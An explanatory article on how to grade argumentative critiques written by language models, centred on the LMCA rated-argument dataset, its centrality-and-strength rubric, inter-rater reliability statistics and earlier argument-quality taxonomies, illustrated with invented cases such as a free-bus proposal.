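# Judging the quality of arguments and critiques written by language models

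## What makes a written argument hard to grade

People ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to review scientific papers, find weak points in policy proposals and object to philosophical claims. Here, a *critique* is a text that tries to show that a position is wrong or badly supported, and the *position* is the text or claim it argues against. Comparing models at this work, or training them to do it better, requires a way to grade their critiques. In arithmetic and much of computer programming, a grader can compare the output with a known answer or run a test, but there is no answer key for a critique.

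### Questions with and without an answer key

Some mathematical arguments can be graded by a mechanical check. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found while working with Anthropic's model Claude. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, put the proof at more than 250,000 pages, with no formal paper to go with it. That was too long for anyone to read in a day, but Alpöge had released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct on November 21, after dozens of people had compiled the code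 and several checking programs, some by third parties and in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. This check did not depend on whether anyone found the proof insightful or well written. People did have to judge whether the formal statement really expresses the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is short and experts had already vetted it.

No such program exists for an objection to utilitarianism, the moral theory that the best action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call such questions conceptual in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They roughly define a conceptual question as one that has no realistically accessible right answer and no widely accepted method for settling it, but on which people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. The last condition excludes questions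 such as what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday, where the answer is also out of reach but debate would not bring anyone closer to it.

Whether a question is conceptual does not depend on how difficult it is. In September 2025, Cooper and colleagues gave the Riemann hypothesis, then still open, as a standard example of a question that is not conceptual, because mathematicians agreed on what would count as an answer. Whether a given chemical causes cancer is not a conceptual question either. Many subjects include both conceptual and non-conceptual questions. Voting theory, for example, includes the mathematical question of whether a set of requirements contradict one another and the conceptual question of which requirements a voting rule ought to meet.

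*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) argues that models are typically worse at tasks nobody can verify by experiment or proof, because training depends on plentiful data and reliable feedback. The paper cites a report on February and March 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts, but were exceptionally strong on problems where progress is easy to verify and many approaches can be tried with little effort. The second finding rests partly on publicly reported anecdotes, and stronger models have come out since. Models' weakness at tasks that are hard to verify is also not fixed, since scores on the index, which combines three tests of reasoning about conceptual questions, have risen steadily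 since late 2024.

Cooper and colleagues built the index for research that relies heavily on argument because no quick experiment can correct it. This includes much of the research on how to govern advanced AI and how to make it act as people intend. They suggest that once models can do this research as well as human experts, AI-assisted work might far exceed what people produce unaided, and a great deal would then depend on whether models get good at it before they acquire dangerous abilities. Even if this forecast is wrong, a developer who cannot tell a good critique from a bad one cannot train a model to write better ones or know which to act on.

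### Three critiques of free buses

An invented example makes the difficulty concrete. Suppose a town councillor writes:

> The town should make its buses free. The fare is what keeps drivers away, so once the fare is gone they will take the bus and traffic will fall. The scheme would cost $4 million a year.

Three readers reply.

- Critique A: "This argument ignores the complexity of transport."
- Critique B: "The scheme would cost $4.1 million a year, not $4 million."
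- Critique C: "Drivers already pay more to park in town than the bus fare costs, so the fare cannot be what stops them."

All three critiques may be free of false statements, but they differ greatly in worth. A is true of almost any transport policy, including a plan for a tram line or a bypass. B attacks a figure that the councillor can correct without changing the rest of the argument. If C is right, the councillor has lost the only reason offered for thinking that traffic will fall. Cooper and colleagues' instructions to raters say that a critique can be perfectly correct and still be very bad, because it nitpicks or claims very little.

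It is harder to say how much C is worth. The councillor might answer that a family of four pays four fares but parks one car, or that many commuters park free at work. A grader who thinks of these replies will mark C down somewhat, but one who pictures a single commuter at a paid car park may not. C also leaves open the possibility that free buses would cut traffic for some other reason. That counts against C if it was supposed to refute the councillor's prediction, but hardly at all if it was supposed to refute the argument for that prediction.

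This question is less purely conceptual than one about utilitarianism, because a town could abolish the fare and count the cars. But a council that must vote before any trial has to decide from the arguments alone, and so does the grader.

Grading a critique always involves two texts, the critique and the position it responds to. Cooper and colleagues imagine that Alice proposes utilitarianism and Bob objects that the theory runs into problems when amounts of well-being are infinite. His objection is sensible if Alice has not dealt with such cases, but nearly irrelevant if she has expressly limited the theory to finite ones. Bob could instead point to examples in which the action with the best consequences seems wrong. That objection is more central to the theory but will always rely on intuition, whereas he can make the point about infinity very hard to dispute. A grader can see all this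 without knowing whether utilitarianism is true, and the project rests on the thesis that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions.

### Four ways of judging

A *rubric* is a written set of criteria, often weighted, that a judge uses to score a text. Cooper and colleagues use one with seven items, each scored from 0 to 1. Centrality is how much of the position would fall if the claims under attack were false, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. The other items are correctness, clarity, dead weight (content that makes no argument, clarifies nothing and gives no relevant information), whether the critique keeps to a single issue, and an overall score. Critique B would get full marks for correctness and almost none for centrality. A single mark out of ten would hide that difference. Even with a rubric, the grader must still decide how much of the councillor's case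 depends on the fare.

In an *expert rating*, a person who knows the subject reads the text and scores it, with or without a rubric. Researchers commonly judge every other method against these scores because they have nothing better. Expert ratings are slow to collect. Cooper and colleagues' raters took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short position with its critique, and by August 2026 the team had 2,140 ratings of 1,461 arguments. Emery Cooper had rated all but 16 of the arguments. The standard in this dataset is therefore largely one person's judgement, which makes the arguments that a second person rated independently an important check.

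A *pairwise preference* is a judgement of which of two texts is better, with no score for either. A judge can prefer C to A without deciding whether C deserves 0.7 or 0.8. But a preference doesn't show how good either text is, so a judge who prefers B to A may still think both are poor. Researchers can also derive preferences from scores, as Cooper and colleagues do when they test whether a model puts two critiques of the same position in the same order as the expert did. They weight each mistake by the gap between the expert's scores, so a model that reverses two critiques scored 0.45 and 0.43 loses only 0.02.

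A *model judge* is a language model used to rate or compare texts. It receives the position and the critique, usually with a rubric and sometimes with a few examples that people have already rated, and returns a score or a choice. Developers use model judges because they can grade far more critiques than any expert has time to read. To test a judge, researchers compare its scores with those of experts, so errors in the expert ratings carry over into the test. A study can combine all four methods. The project by Cooper and colleagues has experts and models apply the same rubric, then compares their scores both directly and pair by pair.

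### Reliability and validity

Each of these methods can be assessed for reliability and validity. *Reliability* is how closely repeated judgements match, whether the same judge grades a text twice or different judges grade it independently. *Validity* is how well the judgements measure what they are supposed to measure. Grading critiques by word count would be perfectly reliable but not valid, because it would measure length rather than quality.

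People who grade prose without a common standard can disagree widely. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had 53 readers grade 300 papers by first-year college students. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives, and the researchers did not try to align their standards. Of the nine possible grades, every paper received at least five, and 94% of papers received at least seven. This range can exaggerate the disagreement, because a single eccentric reader is enough to add another grade. A fairer measure is the correlation between the grades of a typical pair of readers, which the researchers also calculated.

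The usual version, Pearson's correlation coefficient, runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly along a straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relation. Suppose Ruth scores the three bus critiques 0, 0.1 and 0.8, in the order A, B, C, and Omar scores them 0.2, 0.3 and 1. Omar is more generous by 0.2 every time, they never give the same score, and their correlation is exactly 1. Ines gives 0.3, 0 and 0.6. To compare Ruth with Ines, take each score's distance from that rater's own average, which for both of them is 0.3:

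- Ruth: −0.3, −0.2, 0.5
- Ines: 0, −0.3, 0.3

Multiplying the two raters' distances for each critique and adding the products gives 0.21. Dividing that by the square root of 0.38 × 0.18, where 0.38 and 0.18 are the raters' sums of squared distances, gives about 0.80. Ines put A above B and Ruth did the opposite, but both put C well ahead, and C affects the result most.

The median correlation between the scores of Diederich and colleagues' readers was 0.31. Squaring that gives about 0.1, so a straight-line relation to one reader's scores would account for about a tenth of the variation in another's.

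Correlation ignores whether a judge is harsh or generous overall, which is often an advantage when testing model judges. The average overall score in Cooper and colleagues' 2025 collection was a little over 0.3. When Cooper and colleagues measured error by the squared distance from the expert's score, only a few of the leading models did better than a judge who gave every critique that average. A model could do badly on this measure just by scoring critiques too generously. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, instead reports results on the enlarged collection as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even a perfect judge would not reach 100. The benchmark's creators put the *ceiling*, the best score such a judge could expect, at about 85.

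When judges sort texts into categories, such as "sound" and "unsound", the natural measure of agreement is the share of cases on which they agree. But two judges who both reject nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let *p* be the observed agreement and *e* the agreement expected if each judge assigned labels at random while keeping their own overall proportions. Then kappa is (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In each of the following two invented cases, two judges grade 100 critiques and disagree on 12, six in each direction.

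| | Both say sound | Both say unsound | Disagree | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half are sound | 44 | 44 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Few are sound | 4 | 84 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.33 |

In the second case, each judge calls 10 critiques sound and 90 unsound, so they would agree by chance on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 of them. The judges agree as often as in the first case, but kappa is less than half as large. Of the critiques that either judge calls sound, they agree on only four. When good critiques are rare, 88% agreement is little evidence of whether judges can find them.

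Correlation or kappa between judges cannot establish that their grades are valid, because judges may share a mistake or a taste. Diederich and colleagues found that readers shared a core of agreement about the papers' general merit, but that five "schools of thought" accounted for most of the systematic differences in grading. An examiner who hired readers from only one school would probably see agreement rise, but the grades would reflect that school's preferences.

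A model judge can fail in a similar way. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an experiment with the open model Qwen 3.6-27B, before any training on expert ratings. The model was reliable in the sense that it gave a critique and its paraphrase nearly the same score. But it gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the 58 model-written critiques that a human expert had scored at 0.1 or lower, compared with 10% of the 42 human-written critiques that the expert thought equally bad. Fluent, confident prose may have raised the model's scores. Part of the gap may also come from the researchers' use of other model judges to filter the model-written critiques, which somewhat favoured the kind that such judges overrate.

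## Load-bearing criticism: does it hit what the argument depends on?

A claim is load-bearing if its failure would defeat or seriously weaken the position it supports. A load-bearing criticism is one that succeeds against such a claim. In the bus example, Critique C targets a load-bearing claim and Critique B does not. Cooper and colleagues' rubric measures this difference with its two main scores, centrality and strength.

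### The LMCA dataset

Cooper and colleagues call their collection LMCA, for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. Each entry consists of a position, a critique of it and the scores that one or more experts gave the critique. The September 2025 paper describing the collection covers 951 critiques of 442 positions, with 1,458 ratings. The enlarged version of August 2026 has 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. The source breakdown below and all the examples come from the 2025 paper. The dataset is not public, but Epoch AI notes that researchers can request access from Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where most of the team works.

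The positions cover AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and other subjects. The team adapted 168 of them from books, 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums, and 28 from other datasets, some of which contain transcripts of competitive debates. It took another 41 from volunteers' philosophy coursework and wrote 27 by hand. Models wrote most of the text of another 68. These counts add up to two fewer than the stated total.

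Models also wrote 478 of the 951 critiques. To get these, the team generated a large number of critiques, had its best model judges score them all, and kept those on which the judges disagreed most. It added some that the judges had rated highly, whether rightly or wrongly, and made the final choice by hand. This gives the dataset many cases that are hard for models to judge, which is useful in a test. But it also means the critiques are not a fair sample of what models write, so their low scores are poor evidence of how badly models argue in general.

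A critique's quality also correlates with who wrote it. The model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones written by the team are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a judge could do well on the dataset just by picking up on such differences. They hid each critique's source from the rater, except in some early ratings, but they concede that it is often obvious when a model wrote one.

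Centrality and strength matter most of the seven scores, because raters start with their product when setting the overall score. They then adjust it for insight, clarity, errors and padding. Insight and good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6, and a perfect refutation written in rambling, error-ridden prose might get 0.5 instead of 1. The clarity score measures whether a reader who makes an effort can pin down what the critique means, so a dense but rigorous proof gets full marks. The single-issue score doesn't measure quality.

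### Centrality, strength and their product

The American law school admission test includes questions about which statement an argument assumes, or which statement would refute it if true. Cooper and colleagues point out that these are in effect yes-or-no questions about centrality, while their own scale also allows values in between. They made a few of their entries from these questions.

The scale uses *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. To score centrality, a rater imagines someone who fully believes the position and considers what would happen if the claims under attack turned out to be false. If the position is a single statement, centrality is the drop in this person's credence, so a fall from 1 to 0.6 gives a centrality of 0.4. If the position is an argument, centrality is the share of the argument's effect that would disappear. Suppose an argument would raise a reader's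 credence in its conclusion from 0.5 to 0.9, but only to 0.7 without the claim under attack. Losing that claim would halve the argument's effect, so centrality would be 0.5.

A critique's strength is how much it lowers credence in the attacked claims themselves. If someone who had found those claims compelling would go from a credence of 1 to 0.3 after reading the critique, its strength is 0.7.

Multiplying the two scores gives the damage to the position. Let *c* be the centrality of a critique and *s* its strength. After reading it, someone who began with full belief thinks the attacked claim true with probability 1 − *s*, and in that case the position stands. The reader thinks the claim false with probability *s*, and in that case credence in the position is only 1 − *c*. The new credence in the position is therefore

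(1 − *s*) × 1 + *s* × (1 − *c*) = 1 − *sc*

and the position has lost a proportion *sc* of its credence. A critique with centrality 0.5 and strength 0.5 refutes a quarter of the position. A devastating attack on a side remark gets a low product, and so does a feeble attack on the main premise. The calculation assumes that the critique affects the position only through the claims it attacks.

How central a claim is depends on how the rest of the argument uses it. In an example from the rubric, a position relies on two independent claims, X and Y. Each is 50% likely, and either would be enough to establish Z. Z fails only if both are false, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so Z is 75% likely. If a critic refutes X, only Y supports Z, and Z falls to 50%. That is a loss of 25 points out of 75, so the centrality of X is one third. If a critic only halves the probability of X, from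 50% to 25%, Z falls to 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%. That is a loss of one sixth, which equals the strength of the critique (one half) times the centrality of X (one third).

Y also has a centrality of one third, but X and Y together have a centrality of 1, because Z has no support left if both fail. Since centralities don't simply add up, raters have to score the attacked claims in combination. Suppose Ruth attacks only X and refutes it. Her critique has a centrality of one third and a strength of 1. Omar attacks both X and Y, refutes X, and does nothing to weaken Y. His critique has a centrality of 1, but the rubric gives it a strength of one third, so the product is the same as Ruth's and his failed attack on Y doesn't affect his score.

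Refuting X would do almost no damage if the author were certain of Y and mentioned X only as a minor hedge, but it would defeat the whole argument if Z required both X and Y. X is the same claim in all these cases, so nobody can tell whether it is load-bearing without knowing how the argument uses it.

A rater has to work out that place by reading. The philosopher Douglas Walton's theory of argumentation schemes offers more guidance. A scheme is a common pattern of reasoning, such as argument from analogy or argument from consequences, and each comes with critical questions about when such an argument fails. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) tests models' moral reasoning by asking a model the critical questions that fit the kind of argument it has made and scoring its replies. The councillor argues from consequences, so a critic would naturally ask how likely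 scrapping the fare is to cut traffic. That question targets the load-bearing claim, but it fits any policy that someone defends by its results, and it does not measure how much of the case would fall if the answer were unfavourable.

### Two critiques of Aunt Dahlia

Many philosophers hold that no conclusion about what people ought to do follows from premises that only describe what is the case. One position in LMCA claims to have found a counterexample, with characters from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels:

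1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion does follow from the premises. The position's further claim is that both premises are purely descriptive.

One critique objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". All three raters gave it a centrality of 1, because the supposed counterexample would fail if a premise asserted a moral obligation. They rated its strength 0, 0 and 0.1. Premise 1 only reports what Aunt Dahlia thinks, and someone who believed that nobody has moral obligations could accept it.

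Another critique is that the "ought" is in premise 2. The argument works only if premise 2 implies that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes we ought to do something, we ought to do it, which is a claim about obligations. All three raters gave this critique 1 for both centrality and strength.

Both critiques conclude that the argument does not get from "is" to "ought", but the raters scored one at or near 0 overall and the other at or near 1. A rater who marked only the conclusions would have had to score them alike. The difference is easy to miss. Claude Opus 4, a model released by Anthropic in 2025, gave the objection to premise 1 a strength of 0.9.

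Even a unanimous score can depend on the raters' answer to a disputed philosophical question. *Closing the 'Is-Ought' Gap* (Maitzen 1998) discusses Toomas Karmo's thesis that an argument with an ethical conclusion and only non-ethical premises can never be sound, meaning valid with true premises. Applying the thesis requires sorting premises into ethical and non-ethical, and premise 2 is hard to classify. It mentions no obligation, and it would have no moral implications if Aunt Dahlia had opinions only about gardening. A philosopher who classified it as non-ethical for that reason would reject a critique that all three raters gave full strength.

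### How raters divide centrality from strength

In other critiques, centrality is hard to separate from strength. Approval voting lets people vote for as many candidates as they approve of. One position in LMCA recommends it on the grounds that voters find it simple, they can express their preferences honestly without voting strategically, similar candidates do not split the vote, and a wider range of people will stand.

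The critique challenges the claim about honesty and strategy. Alice likes candidates A and B almost equally, with A slightly ahead, and hates C. Her most natural vote is for both A and B. But if C has no chance and B might beat A, she does better to vote for A alone. Approval voting therefore makes Alice think strategically. Four people rated this critique.

| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Product | Overall |
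|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emery Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Lukas Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Chi Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Cooper and Finnveden gave very different scores for both centrality and strength, but the products of their scores are almost equal. Finnveden apparently took the critique to establish a smaller point more firmly. Cooper and colleagues give a simplified example of how this happens. A critic writes that approval voting is bad because it fails an extremely important criterion. Suppose that approval voting does fail the criterion, but that the criterion is not important. The critique then does little damage to the position, but its scores depend on what we take its point to be. If the point is that approval voting fails an important criterion, the critique has high centrality and low strength.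 If the point is only that approval voting fails this criterion, the critique has low centrality and high strength.

The team found this ambiguity so often that it stopped trying to settle disagreements over either score alone, and it uses only the product of the two scores when it tests models. It kept both in the rubric because they help raters think and understand one another.

Multiplying centrality by strength does not make all four raters agree. The products span 0.13, compared with 0.17 for centrality and 0.39 for strength, but multiplying by numbers below 1 shrinks the gaps between ratings. The largest product is about 1.6 times the smallest, compared with 1.5 times for centrality and 1.7 times for strength. Oesterheld and Finnveden agreed almost exactly on centrality but differed over how well the critique succeeded, and combining the scores differently would not remove that disagreement.

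### Hard cases

Critics often refute something the author never said. In an example from the rubric, an author argues that AI can remember everything, which makes AI agents potentially very dangerous. A critic replies that perfect memory does not necessarily make an agent dangerous, and describes a harmless agent that remembers a lot. Raters should give this reply fairly high strength, because the example does refute the claim that perfect memory always brings danger. But they should give it very low centrality, because the author claimed only that perfect memory can bring danger. If a critic misdescribes the position but still argues against something the author did claim, raters should not lower centrality for the misdescription.

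This ruling goes with a policy of reading positions rather literally. Suppose someone writes only that the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates, is more resistant to tactical voting than first-past-the-post. The objection that it elects more extremists then has a centrality of 0, because the author never called it the better system overall. The policy protects authors from critics who attack claims they didn't make. But people often leave their main conclusion unstated, and anyone who read that sentence in a campaign leaflet would understand it as a case for the single transferable vote.

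It is also sometimes unclear what an author has concluded. The raters disagreed about what a blog post by Oesterheld concluded about self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about who, where or when one is. Some thought it concluded only that reasoning about such beliefs still matters to people with pragmatist sympathies, while others thought it also defended pragmatism as compelling. An attack on the post's pragmatist premise is far more central if the second group is right.

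Suppose a critique makes ten arguments, of which nine are worthless and one refutes the position. Under the rubric, its product is generally the same as if the critic had made only the good argument, because the bad arguments don't weaken the refutation. Its correctness score falls, and its overall score may fall too. The product is a good measure of damage to the position but a more doubtful way to grade a text, because somebody has to find the good argument, and a reader who can reliably do that may have little need of the critique. The product also doesn't penalize a critic for making many objections in the hope that one succeeds.

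However, correcting a minor claim cannot make up for failing to refute a major one. A reader of the bus proposal might correct the $4 million figure and also argue, unconvincingly, that drivers do not mind the fare. Nearly all of the critique's centrality comes from its attack on the fare claim, so its strength has to be low even if the corrected figure is right.

Additions that change what the good argument means are an exception, but this exception is hard to apply to model-written critiques. Cooper and colleagues report that models occasionally make a correct point as if by accident, then continue in a way that shows they have not understood it. The raters found it hard to say how much credit the correct point deserved.

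When a position is ambiguous, raters give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. If two readings are equally plausible and the critique refutes only one, it should get a very low score, even though averaging would give 0.5. If the reading that suits the critic is much more plausible, the score falls somewhere in between, and the unfavourable reading counts for somewhat more than its probability. This is reasonable because the critique does no damage if the author meant the other reading. But it penalises the critic for the author's vagueness. "Free buses would transform the town" is harder to refute than "free buses would cut traffic by a tenth", though the precise forecast is more useful to the council. A critic can refute every plausible reading, but this makes the critique longer, and raters may still disagree about which readings are plausible.

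Some objections are right about the text but easy to answer. If the councillor had written that every driver would switch to the bus, a critic could refute this by pointing to one plumber who needs a van for tools. Changing "every driver" to "most drivers" would repair the argument. Under the rubric, a critique is somewhat weaker if the repair is minor and obvious, but it keeps its full strength if the position proposes a method or an experiment. A critic who finds a loophole in a technique for making AI safe should get a high score even if the fix is obvious, probably because someone might carry out the technique exactly as written.

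It can be hard to say which rule applies. A proposed voting system or a definition of knowledge, for example, is partly a theory and partly a method. Drucker and Mahowald describe proposing definitions and refining them through counterexamples as central to philosophical methodology. Such a counterexample is useful because it prompts a repair, so a grader who marks it down because the definition is easy to repair may undervalue an ordinary way of making progress. Still, if the repaired definition keeps everything its author cared about, the counterexample did not hit anything load-bearing.

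The rule on expert opinion is harder to reconcile with the definition of strength. "Most philosophers think dualism is false" gets a strength of 0 as a critique of dualism, the view that mind and body are distinct, because only arguments about the issue itself count. Yet strength is defined as a drop in credence, and someone who learns that most specialists reject a view may reasonably become less confident in it. The rule makes sense if the aim is to measure what a critique adds to the debate, but then strength won't always match how much a reader should lower their credence.

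Raters' background knowledge causes a similar problem. One position in LMCA is that using IVF to select a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critique of it relies on a person-affecting view, on which an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. The selected child would not otherwise have existed, so on this view the parents have wronged nobody. Many people find person-affecting views intuitive, but philosophers have raised serious objections to them. The critique therefore seems fairly strong at first, but a rater who considers those objections will score it lower. The team tried to balance first impressions against background knowledge but did not always agree on how.

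### What centrality leaves out

Cooper and colleagues define correctness as the proportion of a critique that is true. They weight each error by its importance to the critique, not to the position, so a false thesis that takes up half the critique greatly lowers its correctness even if the thesis is irrelevant to the position. A critique can also get a fact wrong and still succeed. If Critique C had overstated the price of parking by a dollar, parking might still cost more than the bus, and the objection would hold. Correctness and strength are guaranteed to match only when nothing in the critique is true, because such a critique cannot refute anything.

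How confidently a critic states an objection affects whether it is correct, but not how strong it is. "The fare is not what stops drivers" and "the fare may not be what stops drivers" have the same target and are equally strong if they come with the same evidence, but the first is more likely to be false.

Centrality also doesn't measure how much an issue matters in the world. Whether a voting system elects extremists may matter more to a country than whether people vote tactically, but it has no bearing on a position that is only about tactical voting. Both critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument got full centrality, though nothing important depends on whether Bertie marries Madeline. A government facing a thousand criticisms of its policies would have to consider how much each policy matters, as well as centrality, to decide which to answer first.

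High centrality is also easy to get. A critique that attacks the conclusion directly will typically score 1, unless it concerns a minor part of the conclusion or an unimportant special case. For example, "Free buses will not cut traffic" is a fully central objection to the councillor's forecast, but it has almost no strength because it gives no reason.

### Cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness

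Before language models could write useful critiques, researchers who wanted computers to assess arguments tried to list what makes an argument good. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) surveys theories from Aristotle onwards and proposes a taxonomy of 15 dimensions. One is overall quality, and the other 14 fall into three groups.

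| Main dimension | What it means | Sub-dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency | The premises are believable, bear on the conclusion and give enough reason to accept it | Local acceptability, local relevance, local sufficiency |
| Effectiveness | The text persuades its audience | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness, arrangement |
| Reasonableness | The text helps to resolve the issue in a way its audience can accept | Global acceptability, global relevance, global sufficiency |

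Wachsmuth and colleagues left strength out of the taxonomy's dimensions because the term's meaning was unclear. Some theorists called an argument strong if it persuades its audience, while others called it strong if it ought to persuade them. LMCA reintroduces the term with its own definition.

To test the taxonomy, three annotators scored short texts from an online debate portal from 1 to 3 on every dimension. They agreed only moderately. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality for the best-matched pair of annotators. A lack of expertise may not explain the low agreement. For *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024), Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues gave 108 undergraduates simplified definitions of the same dimensions. The students agreed with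 one another about as well as the three original annotators had, with an alpha of 0.37 against 0.40.

Scores on the different dimensions were also closely correlated. Cogency and effectiveness differ in principle, since a demagogue can persuade a crowd with bad reasoning, but in these texts their correlation was 0.81. All three main dimensions had correlations above 0.8 with overall quality. A follow-up by Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, found a similar problem with local and global relevance. When lay readers had faulted one argument in a pair for being off topic, expert scores for the two kinds of relevance matched that judgment equally closely, although there were only ten such pairs.

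The taxonomy's main limitation for judging critiques is that it grades a critique largely in isolation from the argument it criticises. Suppose Critique B came with the town's accounts, which prove that free buses would cost $4.1 million. Its premises would be believable, relevant to its conclusion and sufficient for it, so B would be fully cogent. A low score for global relevance could show that B does little to settle whether the buses should be free, but no dimension measures how much the councillor's case depends on the figure. The closest is global sufficiency, which measures whether a text rebuts foreseeable objections to its own argument. Of the 304 texts that all three annotators accepted as arguments, 231 got the lowest score for global sufficiency and only one got the highest.

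*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) calls the 2017 taxonomy the most commonly adopted in its field, and researchers now apply it with language models. *ArgBench* (2026) tests whether models can reproduce ratings from the 2017 collection. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), models compare pairs of arguments on logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality, which correspond to the three main dimensions. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) instructs a model judge to work through all fifteen dimensions before deciding which of two arguments about a moral dilemma shows better reasoning.

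## Generic and empty criticism

Critique A of the bus proposal, "This argument ignores the complexity of transport", attacks no specific claim, so a rater can hardly judge how much of the proposal it would undermine if it succeeded. People call such criticism generic, vague or empty, or more recently "slop". These words cover several faults. A criticism can fit almost any text, tell authors what they obviously knew already, disagree without giving a reason, or contain words that add nothing. The LMCA rubric has a separate ruling on each.

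### Four faults and how the rubric treats them

A *generic* criticism uses nothing particular to the text, so it would fit many others just as well. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a critique whose only objection is that the position does not justify its claims. Such a critique should generally score zero, because a critic has to point out specific flaws. A critic who identifies one unjustified claim in a very long position may score higher, because this at least shows the reader where to look. But the criticism's strength stays low unless the claim was already obviously suspect. Raters should give much more credit for a reason to think a claim is false than for a complaint that it lacks support.

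An objection is *priced in* if it is compatible with the position and entirely obvious to anyone who might have argued for it. Suppose someone recommends a policy because of some advantage, and a critic replies that the policy could have downsides, without naming any. This reply gets a strength of zero, since everyone knows that policies can have downsides. It would be a fair objection if the author had claimed that every policy with this advantage is worth pursuing, because that claim suggests the author overlooked possible downsides.

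Raters should treat an objection as already taken into account only when the position's author clearly must have known it, and should not mark it down because they thought of it themselves while reading. It is often hard to tell from a short text what the author knew, and raters failed to resolve one such dispute after hours of discussion. Cooper and colleagues think that positions with more background information would make this clearer.

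*Bare disagreement* contradicts the author without adding information or evidence. If an author writes that only 10% of people have some property, "which isn't many", the reply that 10% is quite a lot should get a low score unless the critic explains why it is a lot in this context. "The fare is not what keeps drivers away" is bare disagreement with the councillor. Critique C makes the same denial but supports it with the price of parking.

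Critiques get a separate score for *dead weight*, which is content that contributes nothing. The score runs from 0 for no dead weight to 1 for a critique that is all dead weight. Bad arguments and an extra sentence of explanation do not count as dead weight. A complaint about emotional language usually does, unless it helps show that the author has used emotion in place of an argument. Another example in the rubric is "the position doesn't engage with the nuanced complexities of the issue", which is dead weight unless the critic says which complexities and why they matter.

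That example is almost identical to Critique A, which is also generic. It also tells the councillor nothing new, because anyone who proposes to change a town's bus fares knows that transport is complicated. It is not quite bare disagreement, because it does not deny anything the councillor said. A rater might hesitate over the dead-weight score. The rubric suggests that a critique's only point was probably meant as an attack, and a failed attack is not dead weight. Critique A would get an overall score near zero in either case. A second sentence could rescue it, such as "The buses are already full at rush hour, so drivers could not switch even if they wanted to."

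These faults can also occur separately. "The town will have to find $4 million a year" is specific to this proposal, but the councillor who supplied the figure surely knows it. "The councillor writes fondly about buses" is also specific to this text, but it is irrelevant to whether the proposal is sound. Each fault needs a different remedy. Bare disagreement needs a reason, an objection the author has already considered needs evidence that the author underestimated the problem, and an irrelevant remark needs to be deleted.

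### The substitution test

A quick way to spot a generic criticism is to ask whether it would fit unchanged in a critique of another text. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) write that one complaint in a review by Meta's model Llama 4 Scout "could be copy-pasted onto essentially any ML submission". The review called for a fuller analysis of "hyperparameter sensitivity", meaning how much the results depend on settings that researchers choose before training a model. The stated reason was to help readers understand how robust the method was, but the review didn't name a setting or a result that might change.

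Whether a critique would fit other texts depends on which texts we consider. Critique A would fit a plan for a tram line but not a sonnet, so it makes sense to compare texts of the same kind. A generic critique can also pass the test just by adding names. "The free-bus plan ignores the complexity of bus travel" would fit the tram plan if we replaced two words, so a careful reader has to ignore such details.

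A more serious limit is that a general objection can be decisive. Suppose the councillor had cited a study of a town that abolished its fares and saw traffic fall by a tenth in a year. A critic replies that the study has no control group, such as similar towns that kept their fares. Reviewers make the same objection to studies on every subject. But if fuel prices rose that year, traffic might have fallen everywhere, and the study would no longer support the councillor's argument.

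"The study has no control group" is false of many studies, so a reader learns something about this one from it. Critique A is less informative because a critic could accuse almost any transport policy of ignoring complexity. It therefore helps to ask whether a criticism would be *true* of other texts, as well as whether it would make sense there. Even then, a hundred studies might all lack a control group, and the objection would be right about each one. A reader still has to judge how much each study's conclusion depends on comparison with a control group.

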